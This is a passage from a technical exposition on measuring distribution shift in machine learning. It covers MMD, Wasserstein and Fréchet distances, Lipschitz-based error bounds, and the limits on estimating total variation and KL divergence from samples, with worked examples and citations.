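where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The result is the average similarity within each distribution minus the average similarity between them. With m source inputs and n deployment inputs, the estimate is

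1/(m(m−1)) Σ k(x_i, x_j) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σ k(y_i, y_j) − 2/(mn) Σ k(x_i, y_j),

where the first two sums run over pairs of different inputs. Leaving out each input's similarity to itself makes the estimate unbiased, so it can be slightly negative when P and Q are close. The number of kernel evaluations grows with the square of the sample size, though Gretton and colleagues also give a faster approximation whose cost grows linearly.

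With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical. With some other kernels, it can be zero even when they differ. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree two gives an MMD of zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance.

MMD suits shift detection because its unbiased estimate leads to a two-sample test. Many such tests assume that both samples have the same size, but a developer may have a million training photographs and only a thousand from deployment. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, extend the theory to unequal samples, so the developer doesn't have to discard the extra training photographs.

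Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the estimate of MMD has an error of order m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/2), whatever the dimension of the inputs. But MMD itself can shrink as the dimension grows, so the error can still be large relative to it. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 in every direction and means 1 apart, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives an MMD² of 0.18 in one dimension. In 20 dimensions it gives about 0.000005, because almost all pairs of inputs are too far apart to count as similar. Ignoring constants, the bound on the sampling error falls to the size of MMD after about six examples in one dimension and about 190,000 in 20 dimensions. A wider kernel, with σ² = 20, raises the 20-dimensional MMD² to 0.017.

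### The cheapest way to move one distribution onto the other

TV is the smallest share of mismatched pairs in any coupling of source and deployment inputs. The *Wasserstein-1 distance*, W₁, measures how far apart the members of each pair are, not just whether they differ:

W₁(P,Q) = the smallest average distance between paired inputs, over all couplings.

W₁ is also called the earth mover's distance because, if each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, W₁ equals the integral probability metric for functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance.

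Suppose the four kinds of photograph lie one step apart on a brightness scale, in the order night, dusk, day, snow. To turn P into Q, we move 0.2 of the probability one step from day to snow and 0.1 two steps from day to night. Multiplying each amount by the distance it moves gives a total of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. To turn P into Q′, we move 0.2 one step from dusk to day and 0.1 two steps from night to day, so the total is also 0.4.

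W₁ still measures how far apart P and Q are when their supports don't overlap. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example with all of P at one point and all of Q at another, where TV is 1 however close the points are. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) places P and Q on two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. W₁ equals θ, so it goes to zero as the segments approach each other, while TV stays at 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence at ln 2 and KL at infinity until the segments coincide.

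For the altered corner pixel, we can pair each photograph with its altered copy. Suppose each photograph has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values between 0 and 1. The paired photographs differ in only three values, so the distance between them, and therefore W₁, is at most √3 ≈ 1.73. Two unrelated photographs whose values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart. TV is at its maximum here, but the data have moved by at most 1.5% of the distance between two unrelated photographs.

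No two points are farther apart than the diameter of the input space, so TV still bounds W₁ from above: W₁ ≤ diameter × TV. On bounded data, a small TV therefore implies a small W₁, but W₁ can also be small when TV is large.

Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, reweight the labeled source examples to be as close as possible to the deployment inputs in Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages the squared distances between paired points and takes the square root. The best weights come from each deployment input giving its whole weight to the nearest source example. This is the classic nearest-neighbor estimate, and it avoids the separate step of estimating a density ratio. Their theory still assumes that the source covers the deployment inputs. If it doesn't, a snow photograph gets the label of the nearest day photograph, even if that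 label is wrong.

### The Fréchet distance between fitted Gaussians

Computing a Wasserstein distance from large samples is expensive, and the estimate is poor in high dimensions. *MIND* (2026) explains that the *Fréchet distance* arose as a way around both problems. It replaces each dataset by a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same mean and covariance, and takes the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two. With means μ and ν and covariance matrices A and B, this is

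|μ − ν|² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr((A^½ B A^½)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension it is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The best-known version is the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which uses features from an image network named Inception. Developers of image generators use it to compare generated pictures with real ones.

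The Gaussian fit keeps only means and covariances. *FLD+* (2024) gives an example in which the Fréchet distance between a single Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians is zero because they have the same overall mean and covariance. This matters in practice because Inception features of standard image datasets fail normality tests, as *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes.

For the photographs on the brightness scale, the distances compare as follows. The kernel is Gaussian with a width of one step.

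| | From P to Q | From P to Q′ |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| W₁ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Change in the classifier's error | +13.4 points | −2.4 points |

None of the distances is larger for the harmful shift than for the harmless one. The Fréchet distance is nearly five times as large for the harmless shift, because the harmful shift, Q, has the same average brightness as P and differs only in spread. Researchers also use MMD and the Fréchet distance between sets of features to predict lost accuracy, and that use needs separate evidence.

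Sampling error also biases the usual estimate, which puts the sample mean and covariance into the formula. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for d-dimensional Gaussian data with one distribution known, this bias can be of order d²/n for n samples. Inception features have 2,048 dimensions, so d² is about 4.2 million, far more than the customary 50,000 images.

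*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructs a case in which this bias reverses a ranking. The true distances of two distributions from a third were 1123.0 and 1114.8, so the second was closer. With 50,000 samples, the average estimates were 1133.7 and 1136.2, and the second distribution appeared farther away in all 100 repetitions. With 100,000 samples, the order was right every time. The estimates varied so little that repeating the measurement at the smaller sample size would not have revealed the error. The bias depends on the distribution, so estimates from two deployment samples of equal size can have different errors.

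With n samples, the largest part of the bias is a/n for some fixed a, and it can be removed without knowing a. One method computes the distance on two thirds of the N samples and on the remaining third, then doubles the first result and subtracts the second. The two biases, 2 × 3a/(2N) and 3a/N, cancel. Chen and colleagues cancel more terms in the same way, and also propose an estimator whose sample requirement grows only in proportion to d. In their tests on ImageNet image generators, an extrapolation that cancels two terms was about as accurate with 10,000 samples as the simple extrapolation with 50,000. These corrections remove the sampling bias but not the Gaussian assumption. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) prefers MMD for statistical tests partly because of that assumption, and because a Fréchet distance does not directly yield a p-value.

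### A bound for losses that change gradually

W₁ gives an error bound for models whose loss changes gradually. Let loss(x) be the model's average loss on input x, and suppose it changes by at most L, the *Lipschitz constant* of the loss, per unit of distance between inputs. Deriving the bound under covariate shift takes three steps.

1. Pair source inputs x with deployment inputs x′ by any coupling. Target error minus source error is the average of loss(x′) − loss(x) over the pairs.
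2. Each of these differences is at most L times the distance between x and x′.
3. The average is therefore at most L times the average distance. This holds for every coupling, including the cheapest one.

So

target error ≤ source error + L × W₁(P,Q).

On the brightness scale, the photograph classifier's error changes by 15 points between night and dusk, 3 between dusk and day, and 58 between day and snow. L is therefore 0.58, and the ceiling on the error under Q is 4.4% + 0.58 × 0.4 = 27.6%. This is tighter than the TV ceiling of 34.4% but still above the true error of 17.8%.

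But the 58 points come from the error on snow, which the developer cannot measure on source data. The steepest change measurable on source data is 15 points, and L = 0.15 gives a ceiling of 10.4%, which is too low. Q′ contains only day photographs, and the source covers the change from night to day, so L = 0.15 is valid there and the ceiling of 10.4% holds.

The assumption about L applies to the labels as well as the model, because the loss depends on both. If the labels change abruptly between two similar inputs, a smooth model must have a large loss on at least one of them.

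MMD gives a bound of the same form. The error gap is at most B × MMD, where B is the loss function's norm in the kernel's function space, a measure of the function's size and roughness. B is no easier to find than L.

### Finding the Lipschitz constant

W₁ has the units of the input distance, so it must be multiplied by L to bound the change in error. For deep networks, L is usually either unknown or too large for the bound to be useful. A simple upper limit on L is the product of each layer's maximum stretch factor. For 50 layers that can each double a distance, this product is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

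The true constant can be large too. Small, deliberate changes to an image often turn a right answer into a wrong one. If such a change has length 0.5 and raises the loss from 0 to 1, L is at least 2. With L = 2, the bound for the altered corner pixel allows the error to rise by 2 × 1.73, or 346 percentage points, even though the error of a model that ignores the pixel doesn't rise. The backdoored model, which is wrong exactly when the corner is magenta, has no finite L because its loss jumps between almost magenta and magenta. If the loss counts mistakes, the same is true of any classifier whose labels are certain, because the loss jumps at the boundary between two answers. The bound therefore suits numerical predictions and predicted probabilities better than hard decisions.

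Chen and Xia acknowledge that the Lipschitz constants of networks such as ResNet-50 and of Transformers are still hard to analyze. They therefore treat the network's features as the inputs, so that only the last layer's constant is needed. For a linear layer that produces class probabilities, this constant is 1/(2√2) times the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. A developer can calculate it from the weights, but W₁ then measures movement in feature space, where inputs that need different labels can have the same features.

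### Comparing labels across pairs of inputs

Chen and Xia add a term for changes in the label rule. Comparing the source and deployment rules at the same input fails where only one distribution has data. Snow has probability 0.2 in deployment but does not appear in the source data, so the source rule for snow is arbitrary, and the choice can change the measured difference between the rules by 0.2.

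The 2025 preprint *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* compares the source and deployment labeling rules at different inputs. It uses the optimal transport coupling to pair source inputs x with deployment inputs x′. The *concept term* is the average W₁ distance, over these pairs, between the source label distribution at x and the deployment label distribution at x′. Because every x comes from the source and every x′ from deployment, the method uses each rule only where it is defined. The preprint calls this the "pair" shift and the same-input version the "point" shift. The two are equal when P and Q are the same.

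The optimal coupling may not be unique. On the brightness scale, moving 0.1 from day to night gives the same average distance as moving 0.1 from day to dusk and 0.1 from dusk to night. Chen and Xia therefore use *entropic optimal transport*, which adds a penalty, with weight β, for pairings that are far from random. Any positive β makes the optimal coupling unique. The resulting value, the *covariate term*, is at least the average distance between the pairs, so it is safe to use in a bound. A small β keeps it close to W₁.

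The bound is

target error ≤ source error + (L_h × L′) × covariate term + L″ × concept term,

where L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with the input, L′ how fast the loss changes with the output, and L″ how fast it changes with the label. For the absolute difference between output and label, L′ and L″ are 1. The proof extends the three steps above. It pairs labels as well as inputs, and each pair's difference in loss has one part due to the distance between inputs and one due to the distance between labels. The result holds for regression, for several classes and for noisy labels.

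The concept term can be positive under covariate shift, even though the labeling rule stays the same. In the headlight example, suppose that the car needs headlights in snow, as it does at dusk and at night, and that β = 0. Moving P onto Q pairs 0.2 of the probability mass in day with snow and, in the direct version, another 0.1 with night. The labels differ in all these pairs, so the concept term is 0.3. The model that switches on in the dark changes its answer by 1 between dusk and day, so L_h is 1, and the ceiling is 0% + 40% + 30% = 70%. The TV ceiling is 30%, and the true error is 20%.

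Estimating the concept term, like estimating λ, requires labels from deployment. The bound is therefore most useful for diagnosis, since it attributes the loss partly to inputs that moved and partly to labels that differ between neighbors.

### Distances between samples are too large

The obvious estimate of W₁ is the smallest average distance between matched points, over all ways of matching the two samples. In high dimensions it is far too large. Two independent draws from a standard normal distribution in 70 dimensions are typically about √140 ≈ 11.8 apart, and the nearest of many thousands of points is still far away. The estimate is therefore large even when both samples come from the same distribution.

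The excess shrinks as N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size and d the dimension. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give the same rate for bounded data in more than two dimensions. For d = 70, ten times as much data reduces the excess by about 3%, and halving the excess takes 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) times as much data.

Chen and Xia estimate the excess and subtract it. They split the source sample into halves S₁ and S₂ and the deployment sample into halves T₁ and T₂, and compute

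½ W(S₁,T₁)² + ½ W(S₂,T₂)² − ½ W(S₁,S₂)² − ½ W(T₁,T₂)².

The estimate is the square root of this number's absolute value. The first two terms contain the true distance and the excess, while the last two contain only the excess, because each compares two halves of the same dataset. In simulations with normal distributions, the estimate stayed close to the true distance in every case, including 70-dimensional data with a mean shifted by a known amount.

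The formula works well when only the mean moves. If the mean moves by t, the average squared distance is t² + 2d between a source point and a deployment point and 2d within each sample, so subtracting half of each within-sample average leaves t². If instead the mean stays fixed and the standard deviation grows by a factor of s, the true distance is about |s − 1|√d. When the dimension is so high that pairs of each kind are almost equally far apart, the squared distances are about d(1 + s²) between the samples, 2d within the source and 2ds² within the deployment data. The formula then gives d(1 + s²) − d − ds² = 0 and does not detect the shift.

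Chen and Xia prove that the estimate converges to the true distance and that the probability of a large error falls exponentially in N. However, the proof relies on a result that applies only once N exceeds a constant times ε^(−(d+2)), where ε is the acceptable error. For ε = 0.5 and d = 70, ε^(−(d+2)) is about 5 × 10²¹, so the evidence for samples of realistic size comes from the simulations.

The estimate of the concept term is the average difference between the labels of matched examples. It is accurate when the input determines the label, but label noise inflates it. In a test where the true value was 1, noise with standard deviation 0.1 added 0.04 to the estimate, and noise with standard deviation 1 added 0.49.

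### Three experiments

Chen and Xia computed the bound on three tasks, with the absolute difference as the loss and labels from both distributions.

*Enzyme stability.* A Novozymes competition asked participants to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state. The data cover about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. Chen and Xia trained a three-layer network on the 60 families with the lowest error in a preliminary fit, and treated each of the other 120 as a separate deployment. The inputs had only 20 features, and an optimization method gives a usable Lipschitz constant for a network this small. For most of the 120 families, the bound was just above the measured error. Most of the loss came from the concept term, which is consistent with the difficulty thousands of competitors had in predicting for new families.

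The ColoredMNIST task is to sort 70,000 colored images of handwritten digits into two classes, where the relation between color and label differs between training and test data. Chen and Xia computed the bound every 100 training steps from the 128 features of a small image network, and it followed the test error well. Two training methods that reduce the differences between feature distributions, CORAL and one based on MMD, had lower bounds and lower errors than ordinary training. In a separate check on the test set with the color relation reversed, the covariate term was about 0.5 and the concept term about 1.45, so much of the bound on this task depends on deployment labels.

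PACS has 9,991 images of objects in several visual styles. The features were the 2,048 outputs of a ResNet-50, recorded every 20 steps over 1,000 steps of training. The bound was considerably looser here. It still rose and fell with the test error within each run, so it could help a developer choose among checkpoints of one model, but its value was a poor estimate of the error itself.

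## Estimating total variation distance from samples

The examples so far assumed that the share of each kind of photograph was known. In practice, a developer has only a sample of inputs from P and another from Q, and must estimate the distance from them. Total variation (TV) is unusually hard to estimate because it depends on the probability of every event, including events too rare to appear in either sample.

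### Comparing the two samples directly

The direct method applies the TV formula to the shares observed in the samples. This works well with four kinds of photograph. With 10,000 photographs from each of P and Q, the estimate will usually be within 0.01 of the true TV of 0.3.

The method fails when inputs are continuous. The two samples then share no values, so the estimate is 1 for any P and Q, even if they are identical, and collecting more data does not change it.

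Discrete data with many possible values lie between these cases. Suppose that inputs take one of a million values, all equally likely under both P and Q, so that the true TV is 0. The direct method then gives, on average:

| Inputs in each sample | Direct estimate of TV |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 1 million | 0.52 |
| 10 million | 0.18 |
| 100 million | 0.06 |

A value's share of the training sample and its share of the deployment sample differ by chance. The total variation formula sums absolute differences, so these errors add up across a million values instead of canceling.

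Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) show in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* that, for k possible values and n inputs per sample, the worst-case error of the direct method is of order √(k/n), so n has to be many times k for the error to be small. The best possible method has a worst-case error of order √(k/(n ln n)), so with n inputs it is about as accurate as the direct method with n ln n.

The difficulty comes from values that are about equally likely under P and Q, because |p − q| has a sharp corner at p = q. When the observed shares of a value clearly differ, the estimator of Jiao and colleagues uses the observed difference. Otherwise, it replaces |p − q| with a polynomial in p and q that approximates it. Unlike the absolute value, a polynomial can be estimated without bias, so the errors no longer accumulate in one direction.

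*The Power of Linear Estimators* (Valiant and Valiant, 2011) gave the first estimator that needs fewer than k inputs. It needs on the order of k/log k for any fixed accuracy, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a million possible values, k/ln k is about 72,000, ignoring constants. A sample of that size contains at most about 7% of the values, but it still carries information about the rest, because the numbers of values that occur once, twice and so on depend on how many rare values there are. *Estimating the Unseen* (Valiant and Valiant, 2015) gives a sample size of the same order for estimating entropy and the number of distinct values.

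The gain over the direct method is only a logarithmic factor, so estimating TV still requires a sample nearly as large as the number of possible values.

### Why testing for equality is easier

Detecting that P and Q differ at all takes much less data. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, the full version of a conference paper from 2000, do it by counting coincidences, meaning pairs of draws with the same value. Two draws from P coincide with probability ΣP(x)², two from Q with probability ΣQ(x)², and one from each with probability ΣP(x)Q(x). These give the squared distance

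Σ(P(x) − Q(x))² = ΣP(x)² + ΣQ(x)² − 2ΣP(x)Q(x),

which is zero only if P and Q are equal.

Take 10,000 inputs from each distribution, with P again uniform over a million values. Q is either the same as P or uniform over half of the values, in which case TV is 0.5. The expected results are:

| | Q equals P | Q covers half the values |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidences within the source sample | 50 | 50 |
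| Coincidences within the deployment sample | 50 | 100 |
| Coincidences between the samples | 100 | 100 |
| Twice the sum of the first two rows, minus twice the third | 0 | 100 |
| Direct estimate of TV | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When Q equals P, the value in the fourth row typically varies by about 28 by chance, so a value of 100 is good evidence of a shift. The direct estimate is the same with or without the shift. Counting coincidences works with so few inputs because 10,000 draws contain about 50 million pairs.

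Chance variation in the many coincidences among very common values can hide differences among the other values. Batu and colleagues therefore compare the shares of common values directly and count coincidences only among the others. The number of inputs this takes grows like k^(2/3) times a logarithm. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed the logarithm in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013). They showed that the number of inputs needed to tell P = Q from a distance of at least ε is, up to a constant factor, the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and k^(1/2)/ε². For a million values and a fixed ε, that is about 10,000, compared with about 72,000 for estimating the distance. By the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), cutting the chance of a wrong answer from 5% to one in a million raises the k^(2/3) term by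 a factor of only about 1.7.

The coincidence count cannot provide an estimate of TV, because the same squared distance can correspond to very different values of TV. If P and Q are uniform over disjoint halves of a million values, the squared distance is 0.000004 and TV is 1. If Q differs from P only by moving 0.0014 of the probability from one value to another, the squared distance is still about 0.000004, but TV is 0.0014. A test only has to determine whether the squared distance is zero, whereas an estimate of TV also depends on how the difference is spread over the values, most of which never appear in the sample.

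A deployment distribution almost never matches the training distribution exactly, so a test of exact equality will always report a shift given enough data. It is often more useful to test whether TV is below one threshold or above a higher one. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the lower threshold is half the upper one, the test needs on the order of k/log k inputs, as many as estimating TV. For a fixed upper threshold, the test can tolerate differences of order k^(−1/3), about 0.01 for a million values, with roughly the same number of inputs as a test of exact equality. Between these two cases, the number of inputs needed rises smoothly. It depends mainly on the lower threshold divided by the *square* of the upper one, rather than on the plain ratio one might expect.

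### A lower bound from any domain classifier

For continuous inputs, no finite number of samples is guaranteed to be enough to estimate TV accurately. A developer can still find a lower bound, because TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1 for every domain classifier, and a test set measures accuracy well.

Suppose a domain classifier labels 4,000 held-out inputs, 2,000 from P and 2,000 from Q, and gets 80% right.

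1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true accuracy is at least the observed accuracy minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 4,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.9 points.
2. The true accuracy is therefore at least 78.1%, with 95% confidence.
3. So TV is at least 2 × 0.781 − 1 = 0.56.

The calculation does not involve the input dimension, but it requires independent draws and a classifier fixed before the developer looks at the test set. If the developer tries 100 classifiers on the same 4,000 inputs and reports the best, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(100/δ), and an observed accuracy of 80% proves only that TV is at least 0.54.

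With four million test inputs, the bound would rise to 0.599. If the classifier's true accuracy is 80%, more test data cannot raise the bound past 0.6, even though the true TV could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Raising the bound further would require a more accurate classifier.

### No sample gives an upper bound

Earlier sections showed that deployment error is at most source error plus TV, so computing that limit requires an *upper* bound on TV. Without assumptions about P and Q, no finite sample can guarantee an upper bound below 1. For example, if P is continuous, a procedure that takes 10,000 inputs from each side cannot reliably report a number below 1 if that number must be at least TV with 95% probability, whatever the two distributions are.

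1. Draw two trillion inputs from P. Put half of them on list A and the other half on list B.
2. Let one distribution be uniform over list A and the other uniform over list B. They have no input in common, so TV is 1 and the procedure has to report 1 at least 95% of the time.
3. Now draw the two samples of 10,000 inputs from these lists. The chance of drawing any input twice is about one in 10,000. If that does not happen, the samples are simply 20,000 independent draws from P.
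4. Two samples that both come from P itself look exactly the same. There TV is 0, but the procedure still has to report 1 about 95% of the time.

McAllester and Stratos (2018) use a similar argument in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. They show that, because a sample from a very long list rarely contains a repeat, there is a limit to what one can prove about entropy from a sample.

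Samples cannot rule out the absurd possibility that a camera can produce only a trillion particular images. The developer has to exclude it in advance, for example by assuming that the inputs take few distinct values, that the densities are smooth, or that both distributions are normal. The lower bound needs no such assumption because it depends only on how often the classifier answers Q under P and under Q, which the developer can estimate directly from samples.

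No estimator of TV is reliable for all continuous distributions. Jiao and colleagues quote a classic theorem that, at any sample size, every estimator of the best possible two-class classifier's error is off by nearly ¼ on average for some pair of distributions. For a domain classifier, the best possible error is ½ − ½ TV, so the corresponding estimate of TV is off by nearly ½. Always answering ½, without using the data, is never off by more than ½.

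### Small shifts and the choice of cutoff

A domain classifier usually gives each input a score between 0 and 1 and predicts Q when the score is above 0.5. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) shows that this cutoff can miss a shift. In its example, P is a standard normal distribution in 12 dimensions. Q is the same except that 1% of its inputs come from a normal distribution with its mean shifted by 3 in each of two dimensions. The true TV is about 0.0097.

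A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, did no better than chance with a cutoff of 0.5 when tested on 10,000 source inputs and 10,000 deployment inputs. With a cutoff of 0.7, it picked out 75 deployment inputs and only 13 source inputs, a difference that would arise by luck less than once in 1,000 times. Because 99% of deployment inputs look like source inputs, classifying all of them adds a lot of noise. The higher cutoff counts only the few that look unusual.

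Michel and Näf give two lower bounds. The simpler one keeps the cutoff at 0.5 and adds the classifier's accuracy on source inputs to its accuracy on deployment inputs, then subtracts 1 and a margin for sampling error based on the normal distribution. The two samples can differ in size because the bound measures accuracy on each separately. With 4,000 inputs and 80% accuracy on both samples, it gives 0.58, slightly more than Hoeffding's inequality gives, but its guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples.

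The other bound considers all cutoffs at once. It ranks the pooled inputs by score and counts how many source inputs are among the lowest-ranked 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each possible value of TV, it works out how high those counts could plausibly be, and it reports the smallest TV consistent with all the observed counts. In the 12-dimensional example the simpler bound is 0 and this one is 0.0022, which is less than a quarter of the true distance but enough to detect a shift. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025) uses a geometric form of the same idea to score computer-generated graphs. The share of one sample above the cutoff, plotted against the share of the other as the cutoff varies, traces a curve whose greatest height above the diagonal is the lower bound, before any margin for sampling error.

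With N inputs, an ideal classifier and a cutoff of 0.5, a developer can always detect a TV that shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/2) as N grows. For 10,000 inputs, this limit is roughly 0.01. If some deployment inputs are of a kind that never occurs in the source, the limit can be as low as N^(−1), or 0.0001, because a few such inputs are enough to detect the shift. Michel and Näf prove that their bound over all cutoffs always reaches the best rate that any cutoff allows, and they construct a case in which the cutoff of 0.5 does not.

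Michel and Näf applied the method to daily temperature, pressure, precipitation and humidity at 2,592 places around the world, comparing 1979–1999 with 1999–2019. The lower bound was very high in the part of the Pacific off South America where El Niño occurs. At one location in Brazil, only precipitation showed a change on its own, but all four variables together gave a lower bound of about 0.14 for a split in the late 1990s, which would mean that the weather pattern changed on at least 14% of days. The method's guarantee requires independent samples, but the weather on one day is not independent of the weather on the next. Michel and Näf reduced this dependence by using day-to-day changes and by training and testing on separate blocks of time.

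### Estimates that assume a family of distributions

Estimating TV, rather than only bounding it from below, requires knowing that the domain classifier is close to the best possible. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, meet this requirement by assuming that P and Q are both normal. The best classifier for two normal distributions depends only on the input's coordinates, their squares and their products. A logistic classifier with those features can represent it, so with enough data its accuracy approaches the best possible and 2 × accuracy − 1 approaches TV. They also give the matching features for some other families, such as gamma and beta distributions.

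For p-dimensional inputs there are d = (p + 1)(p + 2)/2 features, and the average error of the estimate is at most of order (d ln n/n)^((γ+1)/(γ+2)). The exponent γ is larger when ambiguous inputs, those almost equally likely to come from P or Q, are rarer. With γ = 0 the error shrinks about like n^(−1/2), and with a large γ it shrinks almost like 1/n. Ambiguous inputs are rarer when P and Q are far apart, so large distances are easier to estimate than small ones. For one-dimensional normal distributions with means μ and −μ, the error is of order μ^(−1/3) (ln n/n)^(2/3).

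In simulations with 2 to 12 dimensions, the method's average error stayed at 0.002 or 0.003. An estimate that first fits a smooth density to each sample had an error of 0.008 in two dimensions and 0.115 in eight. But the simulated data were normal, as the method assumes, and estimating the two means and covariance matrices did nearly as well, with errors of 0.003 to 0.005. On real data, the estimate depends heavily on the features. The estimated TV between one set of generated digit images and real ones ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, depending on how Tao and colleagues converted the images into vectors.

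### Density ratios from a classifier

A domain classifier can also estimate the density ratio, which importance weighting needs. Let r(x) be the predicted probability that x came from Q, from a classifier trained on a balanced mix of samples from P and Q. If the predictions are exactly right, then r(x) = Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is r(x)/(1 − r(x)), and the average of |2r(x) − 1| over the mix is the TV. For night photographs, r is 0.2/0.3 = 2/3, so the ratio is 2, which matches 0.2/0.1. Unlike the bound from accuracy, the average is not a guaranteed lower bound on TV when the predictions are wrong, because an overconfident classifier makes it too large.

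Rhodes and colleagues (2020) found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that the method typically works well up to a KL divergence of about 20 nats between P and Q. Beyond that, the estimates are often badly wrong, a problem they call the *density chasm*. They show that the finite sample causes these errors. Even in a one-dimensional problem where the model could represent the true ratio, exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly.

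When two distributions P and Q barely overlap, a classifier trained to tell their samples apart can badly misestimate the density ratio with almost no effect on its training loss. If P and Q are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 10, their KL divergence is 50 nats. At the input 10, which is typical of Q, the true density ratio is e⁵⁰. A classifier that estimates it as e²⁵ is wrong by a factor of about 70 billion, but it still assigns almost all the probability to the right answer, so its training loss is practically the same as with the true ratio. The loss would differ noticeably only on inputs near 5, and the samples contain none.

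Rhodes and colleagues therefore place intermediate distributions between P and Q, estimate the ratio between each neighboring pair, and multiply the results. With ten equal steps in the example, each neighboring pair has means 1 apart and a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) instead trains one classifier on several distributions at once. The chasm has little effect on estimates of TV, which is close to 1 for distributions this far apart, however large the ratio is. It matters for KL, chi-square and importance weights, which depend on the size of the ratio.

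### The limit on certified KL divergence

A better estimator cannot fully solve the problem for KL. McAllester and Stratos prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, a certified lower bound on KL computed from N source inputs cannot reliably exceed log N, even if the developer knows Q exactly.

1. Let P̃ be a mixture that draws from P with probability 1 − 1/N and from Q with probability 1/N.
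2. Every input is at least 1/N times as likely under P̃ as under Q, so KL(Q‖P̃) is at most ln N.
3. With probability at least ¼, a sample of N inputs from P̃ contains none drawn from Q. It is then an ordinary sample from P.
4. A valid lower bound may exceed ln N on samples from P̃ with probability at most δ. On samples from P it can therefore exceed ln N with probability at most 4δ.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the theorem for the usual case, in which the developer has only samples from both distributions.

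The limit is 9.2 nats with 10,000 source inputs and 13.8 with a million. Certifying a KL of 45 nats would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ inputs. In the photograph example, KL(Q‖P) is infinite because the source contains no snow. But a developer with 10,000 source photographs cannot rule out that the source draws one photograph in 10,000 from Q, which would make the divergence only 1.8 nats. TV does not have this problem because changing 1/N of the probability changes TV by at most 1/N, so what the sample missed hardly affects a lower bound.

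### When both distributions are known

TV can be hard to compute even for someone who knows P and Q exactly. Suppose each input consists of 100 independent yes-or-no attributes, and we know the probability of each attribute under both distributions. KL and the Hellinger distance split into one term per attribute, as they do for independent draws, but TV does not, and its definition is a sum over 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible inputs. *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and Meel, 2024) proves that an efficient exact method could also be used to efficiently count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so such a method probably doesn't exist. According to *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022), this remains true even if the attributes have at most three different probabilities under one of the distributions.

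Approximating TV is much easier than computing it exactly. If each input x is drawn from P or Q with equal probability, the expected value of |P(x) − Q(x)|/(P(x) + Q(x)) is exactly TV, so the average over many draws estimates it. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so 10,000 independent draws give a standard error of at most 0.005.

That is enough for most purposes, but not if TV is far below 0.005. Theorists therefore look for methods whose error is a small percentage of TV, however small TV is. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance*, found one for independent attributes whose running time grows polynomially with the number of attributes. *Linear time approximation of the TV distance between product distributions* (2026) gives a faster algorithm, which reads the attributes of each drawn input one at a time, updates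 the probability that the input came from P, and adds up the expected gains in certainty instead of using the noisy final value. When attributes depend on one another, even approximation can be hard. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* proves this for sparse Bayesian networks, in which each attribute depends directly on only a few others.

Mixtures of product distributions are an intermediate case. *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2026) reduces the noise in the estimate by sampling only cases in which the two members of a coupling differ. The running time of earlier algorithms for mixtures grew exponentially with the number of components. Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction*, made the growth polynomial. Their algorithm also goes through the attributes one by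 one, keeping a small weighted selection of the partial inputs seen so far that gives nearly the right total whatever values the remaining attributes take. They checked the proof by computer.

*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) estimates the TV between two models that generate sequences one symbol at a time, as language models do, when the probabilities they supply are noisy. The basic method averages the same ratio and takes about n²σ²/ε⁴ queries for sequences of n symbols, noise σ and accuracy ε. The paper then reduces that number.

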